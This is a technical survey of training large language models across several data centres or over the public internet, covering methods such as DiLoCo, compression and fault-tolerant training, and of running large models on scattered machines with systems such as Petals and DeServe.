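Google has trained its leading models across several sites since at least the first Gemini Ultra. Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, confirmed this in DCD's *Training Google's Gemini* but wouldn't give the number of locations. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that the later model was trained on several pods of 8,960 TPUs each in multiple data centres, and that the pods synchronised at every step.

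Hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour. The software continued training without the affected group of chips at about 97% of normal speed, and each interruption delayed training by tens of seconds instead of ten minutes or more. The TPUs spent 93.4% of the time computing. About 4.5% of the steps were repeats or corrections, so roughly 89% of the time went into steps that advanced the training.

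Google published neither a single-site comparison nor the distances involved, so its results don't show how distance affects training. Epoch AI suspects that the pods were in two to four neighbouring buildings. Meta's job on 98,000 GPUs also ran in several buildings near one another, and messages between buildings took 30 times as long as messages within a rack.

OpenAI has confirmed using more than one cluster to train GPT-4.5, according to *Multicluster training*, a collection of notes. The notes also quote an OpenAI paper that mentions jobs in several data centres on the same electricity grid, which suggests the centres were fairly close together.

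### Announced networks

Several companies have since announced much larger networks but have not published how efficiently these train a model. In October 2025, Microsoft opened a data centre in Atlanta, the second of its Fairwater design, and connected it to the first, in Wisconsin. GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* puts the sites roughly 700 miles (1,100 kilometres) apart, slightly farther than in NVIDIA's test. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a dedicated network with 120,000 miles of fibre and claims that the sites can cut jobs from months to weeks, but gives no measurements to support this.

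The two connected sites may run different jobs rather than train one model in step. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) lists reinforcement learning and producing synthetic training data among the jobs its network can distribute. Much of this work needs far less communication than the training Epoch AI modelled. For example, one site could generate text while the other trains a model.

Google Cloud says it can connect 134,000 of its newest TPUs in one data centre and more than a million across several sites. NVIDIA also sells equipment for linking data centres, and its *What Teams Use to Train Across Multiple Data Centers as One Fabric* says this equipment can make distant clusters work as one system. Both claims are about what the hardware can connect, and a million connected TPUs could still be idle much of the time.

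Meta is building Prometheus, a one-gigawatt cluster spread across several buildings in one region. The network inside a building can typically carry about 4.5 times as much data as its links to the layer above. Training software therefore has to keep most of its traffic within a building, as the groups described by Salpekar and colleagues do.

### Why companies still want large sites

Companies still try to build the largest campuses they can. Transformer takes this as a sign that splitting a run loses a substantial amount of efficiency, but NVIDIA's result suggests the loss is only a few per cent, at least for two sites. There are other reasons to prefer one campus. Long links can fail, and splitting a run complicates saving checkpoints and scheduling work. A company that builds in several states has to deal with different permits, find skilled workers in each place and get permission to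 lay fibre between them.

A single site is also safer if training methods change, because a new method that needs constant communication might not work across several sites. Any method that works across distant sites will also work within one. Crusoe, a data-centre developer, says its planned 1.8-gigawatt site in Wyoming could grow to 10 gigawatts.

The main reason to split training across data centres is electricity supply. The head of NextEra, the largest US electricity company, said some places could readily supply one gigawatt but five would "take some work". Requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid take over 55 months to process, and even the highest-capacity US transmission lines carry only 6 to 7 gigawatts over long distances. Electricity companies also worry about building for one enormous customer that might go bankrupt. Smaller sites can use capacity that already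 exists. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the US grid could supply another 76 gigawatts to data centres if the centres cut back their use for 22 hours a year, when demand is highest.

SemiAnalysis' *Multi-Datacenter Training* also lists construction time and permits among the pressures on single sites, and says that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already planning to train across several campuses. Epoch AI expects companies to get as much power as they can at each site and to split a training run only when they must, most likely at 10 gigawatts or more. Microsoft connected its Fairwater sites well before reaching that size, because land and power were easier to find in two places than in one.

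## Training with infrequent communication, from laboratory tests to the open internet

Low-communication methods such as DiLoCo let sites train a model together without the very fast links needed to exchange gradients at every step. However, the model learns less well, and this effect grows with the number of copies of the model being trained. By the end of 2025, the largest models trained over the public internet had used about a thousandth as much computation as a leading model.

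### How DiLoCo works

DiLoCo comes from Google DeepMind, where Douillard, Feng and colleagues presented it in *DiLoCo* (2023). Training proceeds in rounds:

1. All copies of the model start the round with the same parameters.
2. Each copy trains alone for H steps on its own share of the text, using AdamW, a standard optimiser.
3. Each copy works out how far its parameters have moved since the start of the round, and the copies average these changes.
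4. A second, "outer" optimiser uses the average change to adjust the starting parameters, and every copy begins the next round from the result.

Suppose one parameter starts at 1.00, and after 500 steps it stands at 1.10 in one copy and 1.06 in the other. The average change is 0.08, so plain averaging would give 1.08. DiLoCo's outer optimiser goes further because it has *momentum*, a memory of earlier rounds:

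memory = 0.9 × previous memory + average change

update = 0.7 × (average change + 0.9 × memory)

In the first round the memory is 0.08 and the update is 0.11. If the average change is 0.08 again in the second round, the update grows to 0.15, because changes that point the same way in every round add up. Changes that vary randomly tend to cancel.

Momentum matters more with many copies of the model. Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, trained a model with 178 million parameters with and without momentum. Momentum reduced the final loss from 2.990 to 2.950 with eight copies, and from 3.601 to 3.355 with 128 copies.

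In the original tests, training eight copies of a model with 500 times less communication worked as well as ordinary training. Mittone and Aldinucci (2026) note in *Accelerating Sharded Data Parallelism at Scale with Federated Learning* that the models were small, with 60 to 400 million parameters.

### Longer gaps between exchanges

With a larger H, the machines spend less time waiting, but their copies of the model drift further apart before they are combined. Hewa Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, measured both effects at Pluralis Research, a company that develops methods for training models over the internet. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs and simulated how long the exchanges would take over connections of 100 megabits per second (Mbps).

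By their figures, one exchange takes about as long as 180 training steps, so the GPUs spend H/(H + 180) of their time computing. The table shows this share alongside the model's perplexity after training on 10 billion tokens. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts the next token, so lower is better.

| Method | Steps between exchanges | Time spent computing | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
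| Ordinary data parallelism | 1 | 1% | 17.5 |
| DiLoCo | 100 | 36% | 18.7 |
| DiLoCo | 500 | 74% | 22.7 |
| DiLoCo | 1,000 | 85% | 28.2 |

When machines communicate every 100 steps, DiLoCo processes text more than 60 times as fast as ordinary training over the same connection, and perplexity rises by only 6%. Communicating every 500 steps instead only doubles the speed again, and perplexity rises by another 22%.

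This penalty is much larger than the original DiLoCo results suggest. One reason may be that the run lasted only about 19,000 steps, so copies that exchanged changes every 1,000 steps did so only 19 times. Another may be that Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues used DiLoCo's original settings throughout. When Horoi and colleagues tuned the settings for each interval, their loss rose by only 2% as the interval grew from 30 steps to 240, even though their longest interval allowed only about 28 exchanges.

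Larger models may also tolerate long gaps between exchanges less well. At Pluralis, leaving 1,000 steps between exchanges hardly harmed a 160-million-parameter model but did harm a 600-million-parameter one. If so, tests on small models overstate how well the method would work in a serious training run.

### Sending less data, and sending it in the background

DiLoCo reduces the total amount of data the copies exchange but not the peak. At the end of every round, all the copies send changes for the whole model at once, and training pauses until the exchange finishes. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) lowers the peak by dividing the parameters into fragments and exchanging them at different times. Each copy continues to train while a fragment is in transit and merges in the averaged version a few steps later.

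A later Google system divides the model into 24 fragments and exchanges one at each step, allowing two steps for each exchange to finish. For a 5-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per parameter, a fragment is about 3.3 gigabits. Two sites that take one second per step therefore need a link of about 1.7 gigabits per second. In Google's simulation, ordinary data parallelism needed 104 gigabits per second to keep the same hardware busy 90% of the time.

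#### Compression

Developers can also shrink each message. *Quantisation* sends each number with fewer bits, and *sparsification* sends only some of the numbers, usually the largest changes. Developers can combine the two methods with each other and with DiLoCo.

Quantisation has a fairly sharp limit. In a test with a 2-billion-parameter model, Google's engineers found that sending changes at 4 bits instead of 16 raised the loss by only 0.09%. At 2 bits it rose by 32%, and at 1 bit by 83%.

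Both kinds of compression discard information, and *error feedback* is a common way to recover it. Suppose a parameter should change by 0.03 in each round, but the message format allows only multiples of 0.1. The sender would round 0.03 down to zero every time, and the parameter would never move. With error feedback, the sender stores the unsent 0.03 and adds it to the next change. The sum, 0.06, rounds up to 0.1, so the sender transmits 0.1 and records that it has sent 0.04 too much. Over many rounds, the transmitted changes add up to almost the right total.

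With compression to 4 bits and steps of five seconds instead of one, two sites training the 5-billion-parameter model in the example need about 80 Mbps, not far above a typical home upload speed of 60 Mbps. But each site still has to hold a complete copy of the model. Training a model of this size typically takes 40 to 100 gigabytes of memory, more than most home computers have on their graphics cards.

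#### Working with old results

When copies of the model send data in the background, they keep training while they wait for the average, so the average they receive reflects an earlier version of the model. Streaming DiLoCo tolerates a delay of about five steps without much harm, but on a slow connection the delay may need to be a hundred steps.

In Pluralis's method, each copy of the model starts the next round from its own latest result while the network averages the previous results. Over 200 Mbps connections, the GPUs never have to wait. Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues estimate that training their model on a trillion tokens would take 16 weeks this way, versus 29 with DiLoCo. In their tests, perplexity was 3–4% higher.

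*LACCO* (Kopyshevskiy, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) uses two versions of the model. While the copies train on one version, the network averages the changes they just made to the other, so they never apply an outdated average. In tests with up to 500 million parameters and 16 copies, this gave a lower loss than other methods that overlap a whole exchange with computation.

### The price of many copies

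The internet offers many more than 8 or 16 machines, so the number of copies matters at least as much as bandwidth. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) examines how DiLoCo behaves as model size and the number of copies increase. Epoch AI concludes from the results that using eight copies instead of one has the same effect as dividing the training computation by 1.5.

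If every eightfold increase in the number of copies multiplies the computation needed by another 1.5, a run with 10,000 copies needs about six times as much computation as centralised training. The 10,000 machines would then do the work of about 1,700. Epoch AI calls this extrapolation naive, and it goes far beyond the number of copies in any study described here.

Horoi and colleagues provide a partial check by testing up to 128 copies, whereas earlier studies had stopped at about 20. The copies exchanged changes every 30 steps, and the total batch size and computation stayed the same regardless of the number of copies. They report losses rather than amounts of computation, but their ordinary training runs allow a rough conversion. A model with 512 million parameters reached a loss of 2.633, while one with 178 million reached 2.881 with about an eighth of the computation. Each doubling of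 computation therefore lowered the loss by roughly 3%.

The table uses this rate to estimate how much computation the 512-million-parameter model wasted. A value of 2 means ordinary training could have reached the same loss with half the computation.

| Copies | Extrapolation from 1.5 at eight copies | DiLoCo | IsoLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 16 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| 32 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
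| 64 | 2.2 | 7.1 | 2.1 |

The estimate for eight copies agrees well with Epoch AI's figure. With more copies, DiLoCo's efficiency falls much faster than extrapolated. With 64 copies, the larger model's loss was 2.863, barely better than the smaller model's with ordinary training, so by this estimate the 64 copies did the work of about nine.

IsoLoCo, proposed by Horoi and colleagues, recovers much of the lost performance. A weight matrix can change in many independent directions, and in DiLoCo's averaged update a few are much stronger than the rest. IsoLoCo gives them all the same strength before applying the update. Most of the benefit comes from weakening the strongest directions. At 64 copies, IsoLoCo reduces the penalty to about the level of the naive extrapolation, and with 16 or fewer it does at least as well as ordinary training.

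Larger models might tolerate more copies. With 32 copies, DiLoCo's loss was 6.8% above ordinary training for the 178-million-parameter model and 5.1% for the larger one. Part of the problem is that the copies split a fixed batch, so each trains on very little text per step. With 128 copies of the smaller model, each had only about 4,000 tokens per step, and the loss was 16.5% above ordinary training. A large run can use a much bigger batch, but 10,000 copies would split even DeepSeek-v3's 63-million-token batch into shares of about 6,300 tokens.

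A factor of 6 for 10,000 copies is therefore closer to an optimistic guess than a forecast. In a May 2026 modelling study, Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also found that efficiency falls as the number of small sites grows.

### Keeping a large cluster running

Infrequent communication can help even where bandwidth is plentiful, because it can let part of a cluster fail without stopping the rest. DiLoCo and Streaming DiLoCo don't allow this, because all the copies have to finish each round together. A Google team removed that requirement in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (April 2026).

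The system divides the chips into groups, each of which trains its own copy of the model at its own speed. A central program holds the shared version and runs on ordinary processors, which fail less often than AI chips. At each step, this program collects one fragment of the model from the groups that are ready, averages their changes, giving more weight to groups that have processed more text, and sends the result back. It can proceed with only one group but waits briefly for others if there is time. After a long failure, a group copies the current model from a healthy group and rejoins.

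#### Simulated failures on millions of chips

The team estimated goodput (the share of time spent on useful steps) for clusters far larger than it could test. It assumed that each chip fails once a year on average and that a cluster can pause briefly after a failure, then continue without the failed part.

| Groups | 150,000 chips | 600,000 chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 69% | 40% |
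| 2 | 94% | 80% | 54% |
| 8 | 98% | 94% | 80% |
| 16 | 99% | 96% | 86% |

A cluster divided into 16 groups has about the same goodput as an undivided cluster a sixteenth of the size, because each group pauses only for its own failures. In a cluster of 2.4 million chips, something fails every 13 seconds, and if the whole cluster trains as a single group, it spends more time recovering than training.

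The assumed failure rate is high. Llama 3's training had about one interruption per GPU every six years. At that rate, a cluster would need about 14 million chips to fail as often as the simulated one with 2.4 million. The advantage of dividing a cluster of today's size would therefore be smaller than the last column suggests.

#### Effects on the trained model

To see whether failures harmed learning, the team trained real models on thousands of chips. Whenever a simulated chip failed, it removed the corresponding share of the batch. A 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens had these average test scores:

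| Method | Simulated failures | Goodput | Text tests | Vision tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 100% | 70.1 | 58.7 |
| Ordinary training | 1.2 million chips | 58% | 69.7 | 59.4 |
| Eight groups | None | 100% | 69.8 | 58.8 |
| Eight groups | 1.2 million chips | 88% | 69.8 | 58.6 |

These differences are too small and inconsistent to show any disadvantage. But test scores are an insensitive measure of wasted computation. In a separate comparison using ordinary training, the team's 9-billion-parameter model used 3.5 times as much computation as its 5-billion-parameter model and scored 5 points higher on the text average and 7 points higher on the vision average. At that rate, a 1.5-fold waste of computation would lower the scores by only about 2 points.

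In the same comparison, dividing the chips into eight groups barely changed the text scores, but the vision averages were 2.1 points lower for the smaller model and 0.9 lower for the larger one. The 5-billion-parameter model did worse on all seven vision tests. Some skills could therefore still suffer a penalty of the size Epoch AI estimates, although there was no sign of one in the trillion-token run. With 16 groups, a 2-billion-parameter model also scored slightly lower on text, a gap the Google team expects to shrink with larger models and longer training.

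Even a 1.5-fold overhead could be worthwhile on a very unreliable cluster. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips, eight groups spend twice as large a share of their time on useful steps as a single group does.

#### Uneven and borrowed hardware

Another test mixed two types of TPU, so some groups ran more slowly. Waiting for all eight groups at every exchange reduced goodput to 84%. Proceeding as soon as one group was ready raised it to 100%, but the average vision score fell from 37.6 to 25.7 because most exchanges then included only one group's work. Adding the brief wait gave slower groups time to contribute, which raised the score back to 37.0 and kept goodput at 100%.

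The team also tried adding chips that were available only part of the time. A 2-billion-parameter model did half of its training on a fixed set of chips and the other half with extra ones. With four times as many chips for that half, the reported training time was 0.62 of the time without extra chips. Perfect scaling would give 0.5 + 0.5/4 = 0.625. The reported times for 25%, 50% and 100% more chips were 0.90, 0.83 and 0.75, which also match this calculation.

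The team does not say whether it measured or calculated these times. Real measurements would normally include some delay, so such a close match suggests the team calculated them. The test scores are better evidence, and they show that the model learned about as well when groups joined and left during training.

The run across four US regions, described in the previous section, tested training over real distances. Its eight groups trained at about the same speed as they would have in one data centre. Ordinary training over the same links was more than 10 to 20 times slower, but the team calls this comparison somewhat contrived because it made no effort to reserve bandwidth.

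#### Infrequent communication inside a supercomputer

Mittone and Aldinucci used a similar idea within a single machine. They divided 512 A100 GPUs into groups, each of which trained in the ordinary way and only occasionally averaged its model with those of the other groups. For an 8-billion-parameter model, this method processed text up to eight times as fast as ordinary sharded training across all the GPUs.

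It also reached a perplexity up to 4.5 times lower, but this comparison is less convincing. Both methods used the same settings, and the batch in the ordinary run grew with the number of GPUs, so that run made fewer updates for the same amount of text. A developer would normally adjust the settings for such a large batch, which would probably narrow the gap.

### Runs over the public internet

Folding@home is the largest volunteer computing project so far. Volunteers' computers simulate how proteins move, which helps researchers look for drugs. At its peak it reached 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined at the time, according to Epoch AI. It could grow so large because its jobs were nearly independent. Each computer could download a small task, work on it for a long time and return the result without contacting the others.

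A hundred days at that speed would be 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about what it took to train GPT-4 or Llama 3. But these computers could not have trained such a model together at close to full efficiency, because they would have had to exchange data and few of them could have held a complete copy of the model.

#### Whole copies on well-connected machines

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens with contributors connected over the internet. The contributors used DiLoCo, with 100 steps between exchanges, and sent their changes at 8 bits per parameter. In each round they computed for about 38 minutes and then synchronised for 7, so they were computing 84% of the time.

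These figures also show that the contributors had better connections than most homes. Each exchange involved about 80 gigabits, which a contributor would have to send roughly twice if the machines passed data around a ring. Sending that much in 7 minutes takes nearly 400 Mbps, more than six times a typical home upload speed.

The finished model was about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, which was trained with a similar amount of computation at around the same time. This suggests that the method did not waste much computation, although one comparison between models with different designs and purposes can't rule out that it increased the computation needed by a factor of 1.5 or 2.

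Epoch AI thinks newer techniques would allow much larger training runs over the same connections. Sending each change in 4 bits instead of 8, and sending only a quarter of the changes, would make room for a model eight times larger, which would use 64 times as much computation. Exchanging data while computation continues could roughly double the model's size again. Together, these steps would raise the total from INTELLECT-1's 6 × 10^22 FLOP to about 1.5 × 10^25. But this estimate covers only bandwidth, and developers have not yet tested all these techniques together at that scale.

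In December 2025, Covenant AI was training Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, on its Templar network. The training run used SparseLoCo, which combines DiLoCo with quantisation and sparsification. By the Chinchilla rule, training a model of that size takes about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, ten times as much as INTELLECT-1.

#### A model split between volunteers

Pluralis used pipeline parallelism over the internet, so each machine holds only a few layers of the model. This lets people with ordinary graphics cards contribute to a model too large for any one of their cards, but the machines have to pass data on for every piece of text instead of once every few hundred steps.

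This becomes easier as models get wider. Doubling the width of a layer doubles the data sent to the next machine but quadruples the arithmetic, so each machine does more computing for each number it sends. The traffic is still heavy. A model with 8 billion parameters typically passes on about 4,000 numbers per token. At 16 bits each, a home connection could upload the numbers for only about 900 tokens per second.

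Pluralis constrained these numbers so that its software could compress them up to a hundredfold. That would raise the limit to about 90,000 tokens per second. The company trained an 8-billion-parameter model with this method and a 7.5-billion-parameter one on a network of volunteers.

#### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning suits scattered machines better than either of these approaches. The model attempts each problem many times, software scores the attempts, and an optimiser adjusts the model to make the successful ones more likely. Producing the attempts takes much of the computing time, and machines can do it independently.

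Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 nodes to train an existing 32-billion-parameter model in this way. Every node needed updated copies of the model, each about 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. But the nodes could keep using an older version while a new one arrived, and this kind of training still works with versions two to five steps out of date. The run also discarded problems on which all attempts scored the same, because the model can't learn anything from them. This increased the share of work that needed no coordination, and the nodes producing attempts used four times as much computation as those updating the model.

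For its larger successor, INTELLECT-3, Prime Intellect used a centralised cluster instead.

### The gap to the largest training runs

The largest training runs over the internet that Epoch AI found in its December 2025 survey used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used to train leading models such as Grok 4. Templar, the largest active network, had an effective speed of 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s. That matches about 2,600 H100s running as efficiently as Meta's did for Llama 3, and is about 1/300 of the speed of a leading AI data centre.

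The largest training runs over the internet started tiny but grew 600,000-fold in compute between 2020 and 2025, or about 20-fold a year, while the largest runs overall grew about fivefold a year. If both trends have continued since the survey, the largest run overall now uses about 350 times as much compute as the largest internet run. If internet runs have not grown since then, the ratio is about 1,700, assuming that the largest run overall has reached the 10^27 FLOP that the earlier projection gives for late 2026.

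Epoch AI calculates that internet training would catch up in five and a half years if both trends held, but it doesn't expect them to. At 20 times a year, internet runs would grow more than ten-million-fold in that time. Epoch looked at Folding@home and the roughly $30 billion of equipment behind Bitcoin to judge how much growth is realistic, and concluded that internet runs could become 50 to 5,000 times larger. It suggests that rapid growth could last another three to six years, but at 20 times a year even a 5,000-fold increase would take less than three years.

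The lower end of that range also looks optimistic for the largest network. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project in history, peaked at only 2.7 times Templar's speed. A training network of that size would still be about a hundred times slower than a leading data centre. Growing much larger would probably require paying contributors, as Bitcoin does. The richest companies have little reason to do this, since they can build data centres that use the same chips more efficiently.

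## Running one large model on scattered machines

Computers linked by the internet can run a model too large for any one of them and produce hundreds of tokens per second in total. Each answer is generated much more slowly, typically at one to four tokens per second in published tests, because every token has to pass through all the machines before the next one can start.

### Why text generation is serial

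During training the whole text is already available, so a model can process thousands of tokens in one pass, but it has to generate text one token at a time. *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023) shows how this affects communication between machines. If a model's n layers are spread over different machines, training on a passage of t tokens takes a number of communication rounds proportional to n, while generating the same passage takes a number proportional to n × t. Generating a 500-token answer therefore takes 500 times as many rounds as training on it, and each round adds network delay.

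### Memory matters more than arithmetic

People usually split a model across machines because it doesn't fit on one, rather than because one is too slow. *Petals* (Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters. A gaming card such as the RTX 3070 can do the arithmetic for one BLOOM token in less than a second. But the weights take 352 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so 44 cards with 8 gigabytes each are needed to hold them.

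One card could instead keep the weights in the computer's ordinary memory and fetch them as needed. Even at 8 bits per parameter, fetching all of BLOOM's weights takes at least 5.5 seconds per token. The intermediate results passed between layers are only about 24 kilobytes per token in a model of this size, so sending them to another continent is much faster than moving the weights within one computer.

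Memory bandwidth also limits the speed on each machine, as it does in a data centre. *Beneath the Tokens* (2026) reports that a central operation in ordinary text generation ran close to the GPU's memory-bandwidth limit. *DeServe* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) timed one step of generation with different numbers of streams, which are separate texts in progress. A step took 66.6 milliseconds for one stream and 89.1 milliseconds for 128 streams together. The GPUs produced 128 times as many tokens in about a third more time, so most of their arithmetic capacity was unused with a single stream.

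### An 80-layer model at a distance

Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers. Tensor parallelism uses two all-reduces per layer, so each token needs 160. These add 1.6 milliseconds per token at 10 microseconds each, as in a single server, but 8 seconds at 50 milliseconds each. The second figure is optimistic for distant machines, because an all-reduce over an eight-machine ring takes 14 rounds. At 50 milliseconds per round, a single token would take almost two minutes.

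Pipeline parallelism gives each of eight machines a group of ten layers. Each token then needs seven messages between machines and one more to return the result to the first machine. At 50 milliseconds each, the messages take 0.4 seconds, so one stream gets at most 2.5 tokens per second. Message size hardly matters, because each message contains 8,192 numbers, or about 16 kilobytes, which a home connection can upload in about 2 milliseconds.

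Spreading the layers over 16 machines would double the delay to 0.8 seconds. Once the model fits into memory, extra machines slow down a single stream.

### Filling the waiting time

Suppose each of the eight machines needs 10 milliseconds to compute its ten layers. With the 50-millisecond network delay at each machine, a token takes 8 × (10 + 50) = 480 milliseconds, so the stream runs at 2.1 tokens per second and each machine is idle 98% of the time. While one stream's data is travelling, the machines can work on other streams. With 48 streams spaced 10 milliseconds apart, every machine is always busy and the group produces 100 tokens per second, though each stream still gets only 2.1.

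Processing streams in batches raises the total further. In Wu and colleagues' timings, a step with 32 streams takes about 15% longer than a step with one, so batches of 32 could bring the total to about 2,800 tokens per second.

Memory and upload speed would limit the total well before that. For each stream, the machines store intermediate results from all earlier tokens, called the *key-value cache*. In Llama 3 70B, this takes 1.25 gigabytes for a text of 4,096 tokens. Eight gaming cards with 24 gigabytes each have room for about 50 such streams after loading the weights, but batches of 32 would require well over a thousand streams. At 16 kilobytes per token, a home connection that uploads 60 Mbps can pass on only about 460 tokens per second, however many streams share it.

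Wu and colleagues built DeServe to get around the memory limit. It moves the caches of waiting streams into ordinary memory and brings them back just before the GPU uses them. It also adjusts the number of batches to suit the network delay. They tested it on Google Cloud machines within one region, then on machines in the eastern and western United States with a delay of 58 milliseconds. The table compares its total output, in tokens per second, with that of vLLM, a widely used program for running models.

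| Software | One region | Across the US |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, tensor parallelism | 253 | Failed |
| vLLM, pipeline parallelism | 89 | 37 |
| DeServe without the two techniques | 195 | 138 |
| DeServe | 445 | 434 |

Distance reduced the output of vLLM's pipeline by 58% and DeServe's by less than 3%. Even with a simulated delay of 256 milliseconds, DeServe produced 443 tokens per second. This is good evidence that interleaving can hide network delay almost completely when the aim is total output. Wu and colleagues' headline claim, a 6.7- to 12.6-fold improvement over vLLM in slow networks, is weaker evidence about the effect of distance, because DeServe was already five times as fast as vLLM's pipeline within one region. They don't report how quickly individual answers arrived.

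### Petals and the systems that followed

Petals showed early on that volunteers could run a very large model together. Each volunteer's computer holds a few consecutive layers, and the user's computer finds the fastest chain of machines that together hold the whole model. In 2022, 14 servers in homes and university laboratories across Europe and North America ran BLOOM at 0.83 tokens per second for one user. A single GPU fetching weights from main memory could reach at most 0.18 tokens per second.

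Tests with simulated delays support the calculation for the 80-layer model. In 2023, Borzunov and colleagues ran Llama 2 70B on three GPUs and raised the round-trip delay from under 5 milliseconds to 100. Speed fell from 2.29 to 1.57 tokens per second, so each token took 0.2 seconds longer. That equals four one-way trips of 50 milliseconds, from the user through three servers and back. With BLOOM on 12 simulated servers, the same calculation gives an added delay of 0.65 seconds per token, but the measured increase was 0.95, so long chains can be slower than the simple formula predicts.

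When eight people used Petals on the 12 servers at once, each person's speed fell by only about 20%, so their combined speed was more than six times that of one person using it alone.

#### When volunteers disconnect

A machine that leaves takes its part of the key-value cache with it. If 1% of messages fail and each token passes through four machines, the chance of finishing a 128-token text without a failure is about 0.6%. Petals therefore keeps a copy of everything the user's computer has sent to each stage, which a replacement machine uses to rebuild the missing cache.

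Borzunov and colleagues compared Petals with restarting after each failure, using a 7-billion-parameter model and simulated failures. Raising the failure rate from zero to 1% cut the speed from 17.1 to 0.18 tokens per second with restarting, and from 11.4 to 3.4 with Petals.

Petals doesn't protect users from dishonest volunteers. Whoever holds the first layers can reconstruct the user's text, and any machine can return false results.

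#### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Later projects have mostly tried to choose better chains and send less data. *Optimizing Resource Allocation for Geographically-Distributed Inference by Large Language Models* (2025) examines how to place layers and route requests in Petals. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) describes other related systems, including exo, which connects a person's assorted consumer devices.

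*Parallax* (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses as few machines as possible for each copy of the model and the remaining machines for more copies. In its tests, Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, ran on seven gaming cards in separate data centres about 10 milliseconds apart. In the most favourable comparison, the system completed 0.40 requests per second, against 0.11 for an earlier system, HexGen. The paper also reports average delays as short as 37.6 milliseconds, which is far too short for a complete answer, so it is hard to tell how fast a user would receive text.

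*Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2026) gives clearer figures for BloomBee, an extension of Petals. The researchers connected three GPUs, one each in California, New Jersey and Canada, over links of 280 to 643 Mbps and ran the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA with 32 streams.

| System and model | Machines | Streams | Total tokens per second | Tokens per second for each stream |
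|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petals, BLOOM-176B | 14 servers, Europe and North America | 1 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Petals, Llama 2 70B | 3 GPUs, simulated 100 ms round trip | 1 | 1.57 | 1.57 |
| DeServe, apparently Llama 3 70B | Two US regions | Many | 434 | Not reported |
| Petals, LLaMA-30B | California, New Jersey and Canada | 32 | 89 | 2.8 |
| BloomBee, LLaMA-30B | California, New Jersey and Canada | 32 | 108 | 3.4 |

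Distance only partly explains these low speeds. Even on three newer GPUs in a single cluster, linked at 45 gigabits per second, BloomBee without its optimisations produced 104 tokens per second, or 3.3 per stream. Better software could therefore speed up scattered systems, although it can't reduce the time a message takes to travel.

### How fast a data centre could run the same model

*Inference economics of language models* gives a simple estimate of the time per token inside a data centre, which is the time the GPUs take to read their shares of the weights plus the time they wait for the all-reduces. Llama 3 70B takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so each of eight GPUs reads 17.5 gigabytes. On H100s this takes 5.2 milliseconds, and the 160 all-reduces add 1.6 milliseconds, for a limit of about 150 tokens per second. On NVIDIA's newer Rubin GPUs the limit is about 400.

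Actual speeds are lower because the estimate leaves out software overhead and the time to read the key-value cache. But the estimated limits are 60 to 160 times the 2.5 tokens per second that eight distant machines could reach with a 50-millisecond delay between machines. The gap in total output can be much smaller, as DeServe's results show.

### Guessing several tokens ahead

*Speculative decoding* reduces the number of trips through the network. *Distributed LLM Inference via Communication-Efficient Speculative Decoding* (2026) describes how a small draft model proposes several tokens, one after another, and the large model then checks them all in a single pass. This pass takes little longer than producing one token because the large model reads its weights only once. The large model accepts the proposed tokens up to the first one it rejects, then supplies the next token itself. The rule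 for accepting tokens ensures that the output follows the same probabilities as the large model alone.

In the 80-layer example, if each pass yields four tokens on average, they share the 0.4 seconds of delay, and the limit rises from 2.5 to 10 tokens per second.

*Speculative Decoding in Decentralized LLM Inference* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports speed-ups of up to 2.6 times with models of 8 billion parameters. The system also accepts less important tokens more readily, so it no longer guarantees the same probabilities as ordinary generation. On a programming test, an existing method with strict checks was already 2.3 times as fast as ordinary generation, and relaxing the checks raised this to 2.6. With the loosest checks, the score on that test fell from 85% to 80%. The machines were connected by 100-gigabit InfiniBand, so the experiment doesn't show what happens over long distances.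 The benefit could be larger there, because speculation avoids some network delays and each delay would be longer.

Speculation works less well in combination with large batches. The machines have to send data for every proposed token, including those that the model later rejects. Chen and colleagues give a formula for the lowest bandwidth at which it helps:

minimum bandwidth = B(N − a)D / ((a − 1)t + (a − m)p − c/n)

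Here n is the number of machines, B the number of streams, N the number of proposed tokens, a the average number of tokens gained per pass, and D the data per token. The delay per message is t, and the computing time per machine is p. Drafting the proposed tokens takes time c, and checking them takes m times as long as an ordinary pass.

This example assumes eight proposed tokens, four tokens gained, 16 kilobytes per token, a delay of 50 milliseconds and 10 milliseconds of computing per machine. It also assumes that drafting takes 40 milliseconds and checking takes no longer than an ordinary pass. One stream then needs only 3 Mbps, but a batch of 32 needs 96 Mbps, more than a typical home connection can upload.

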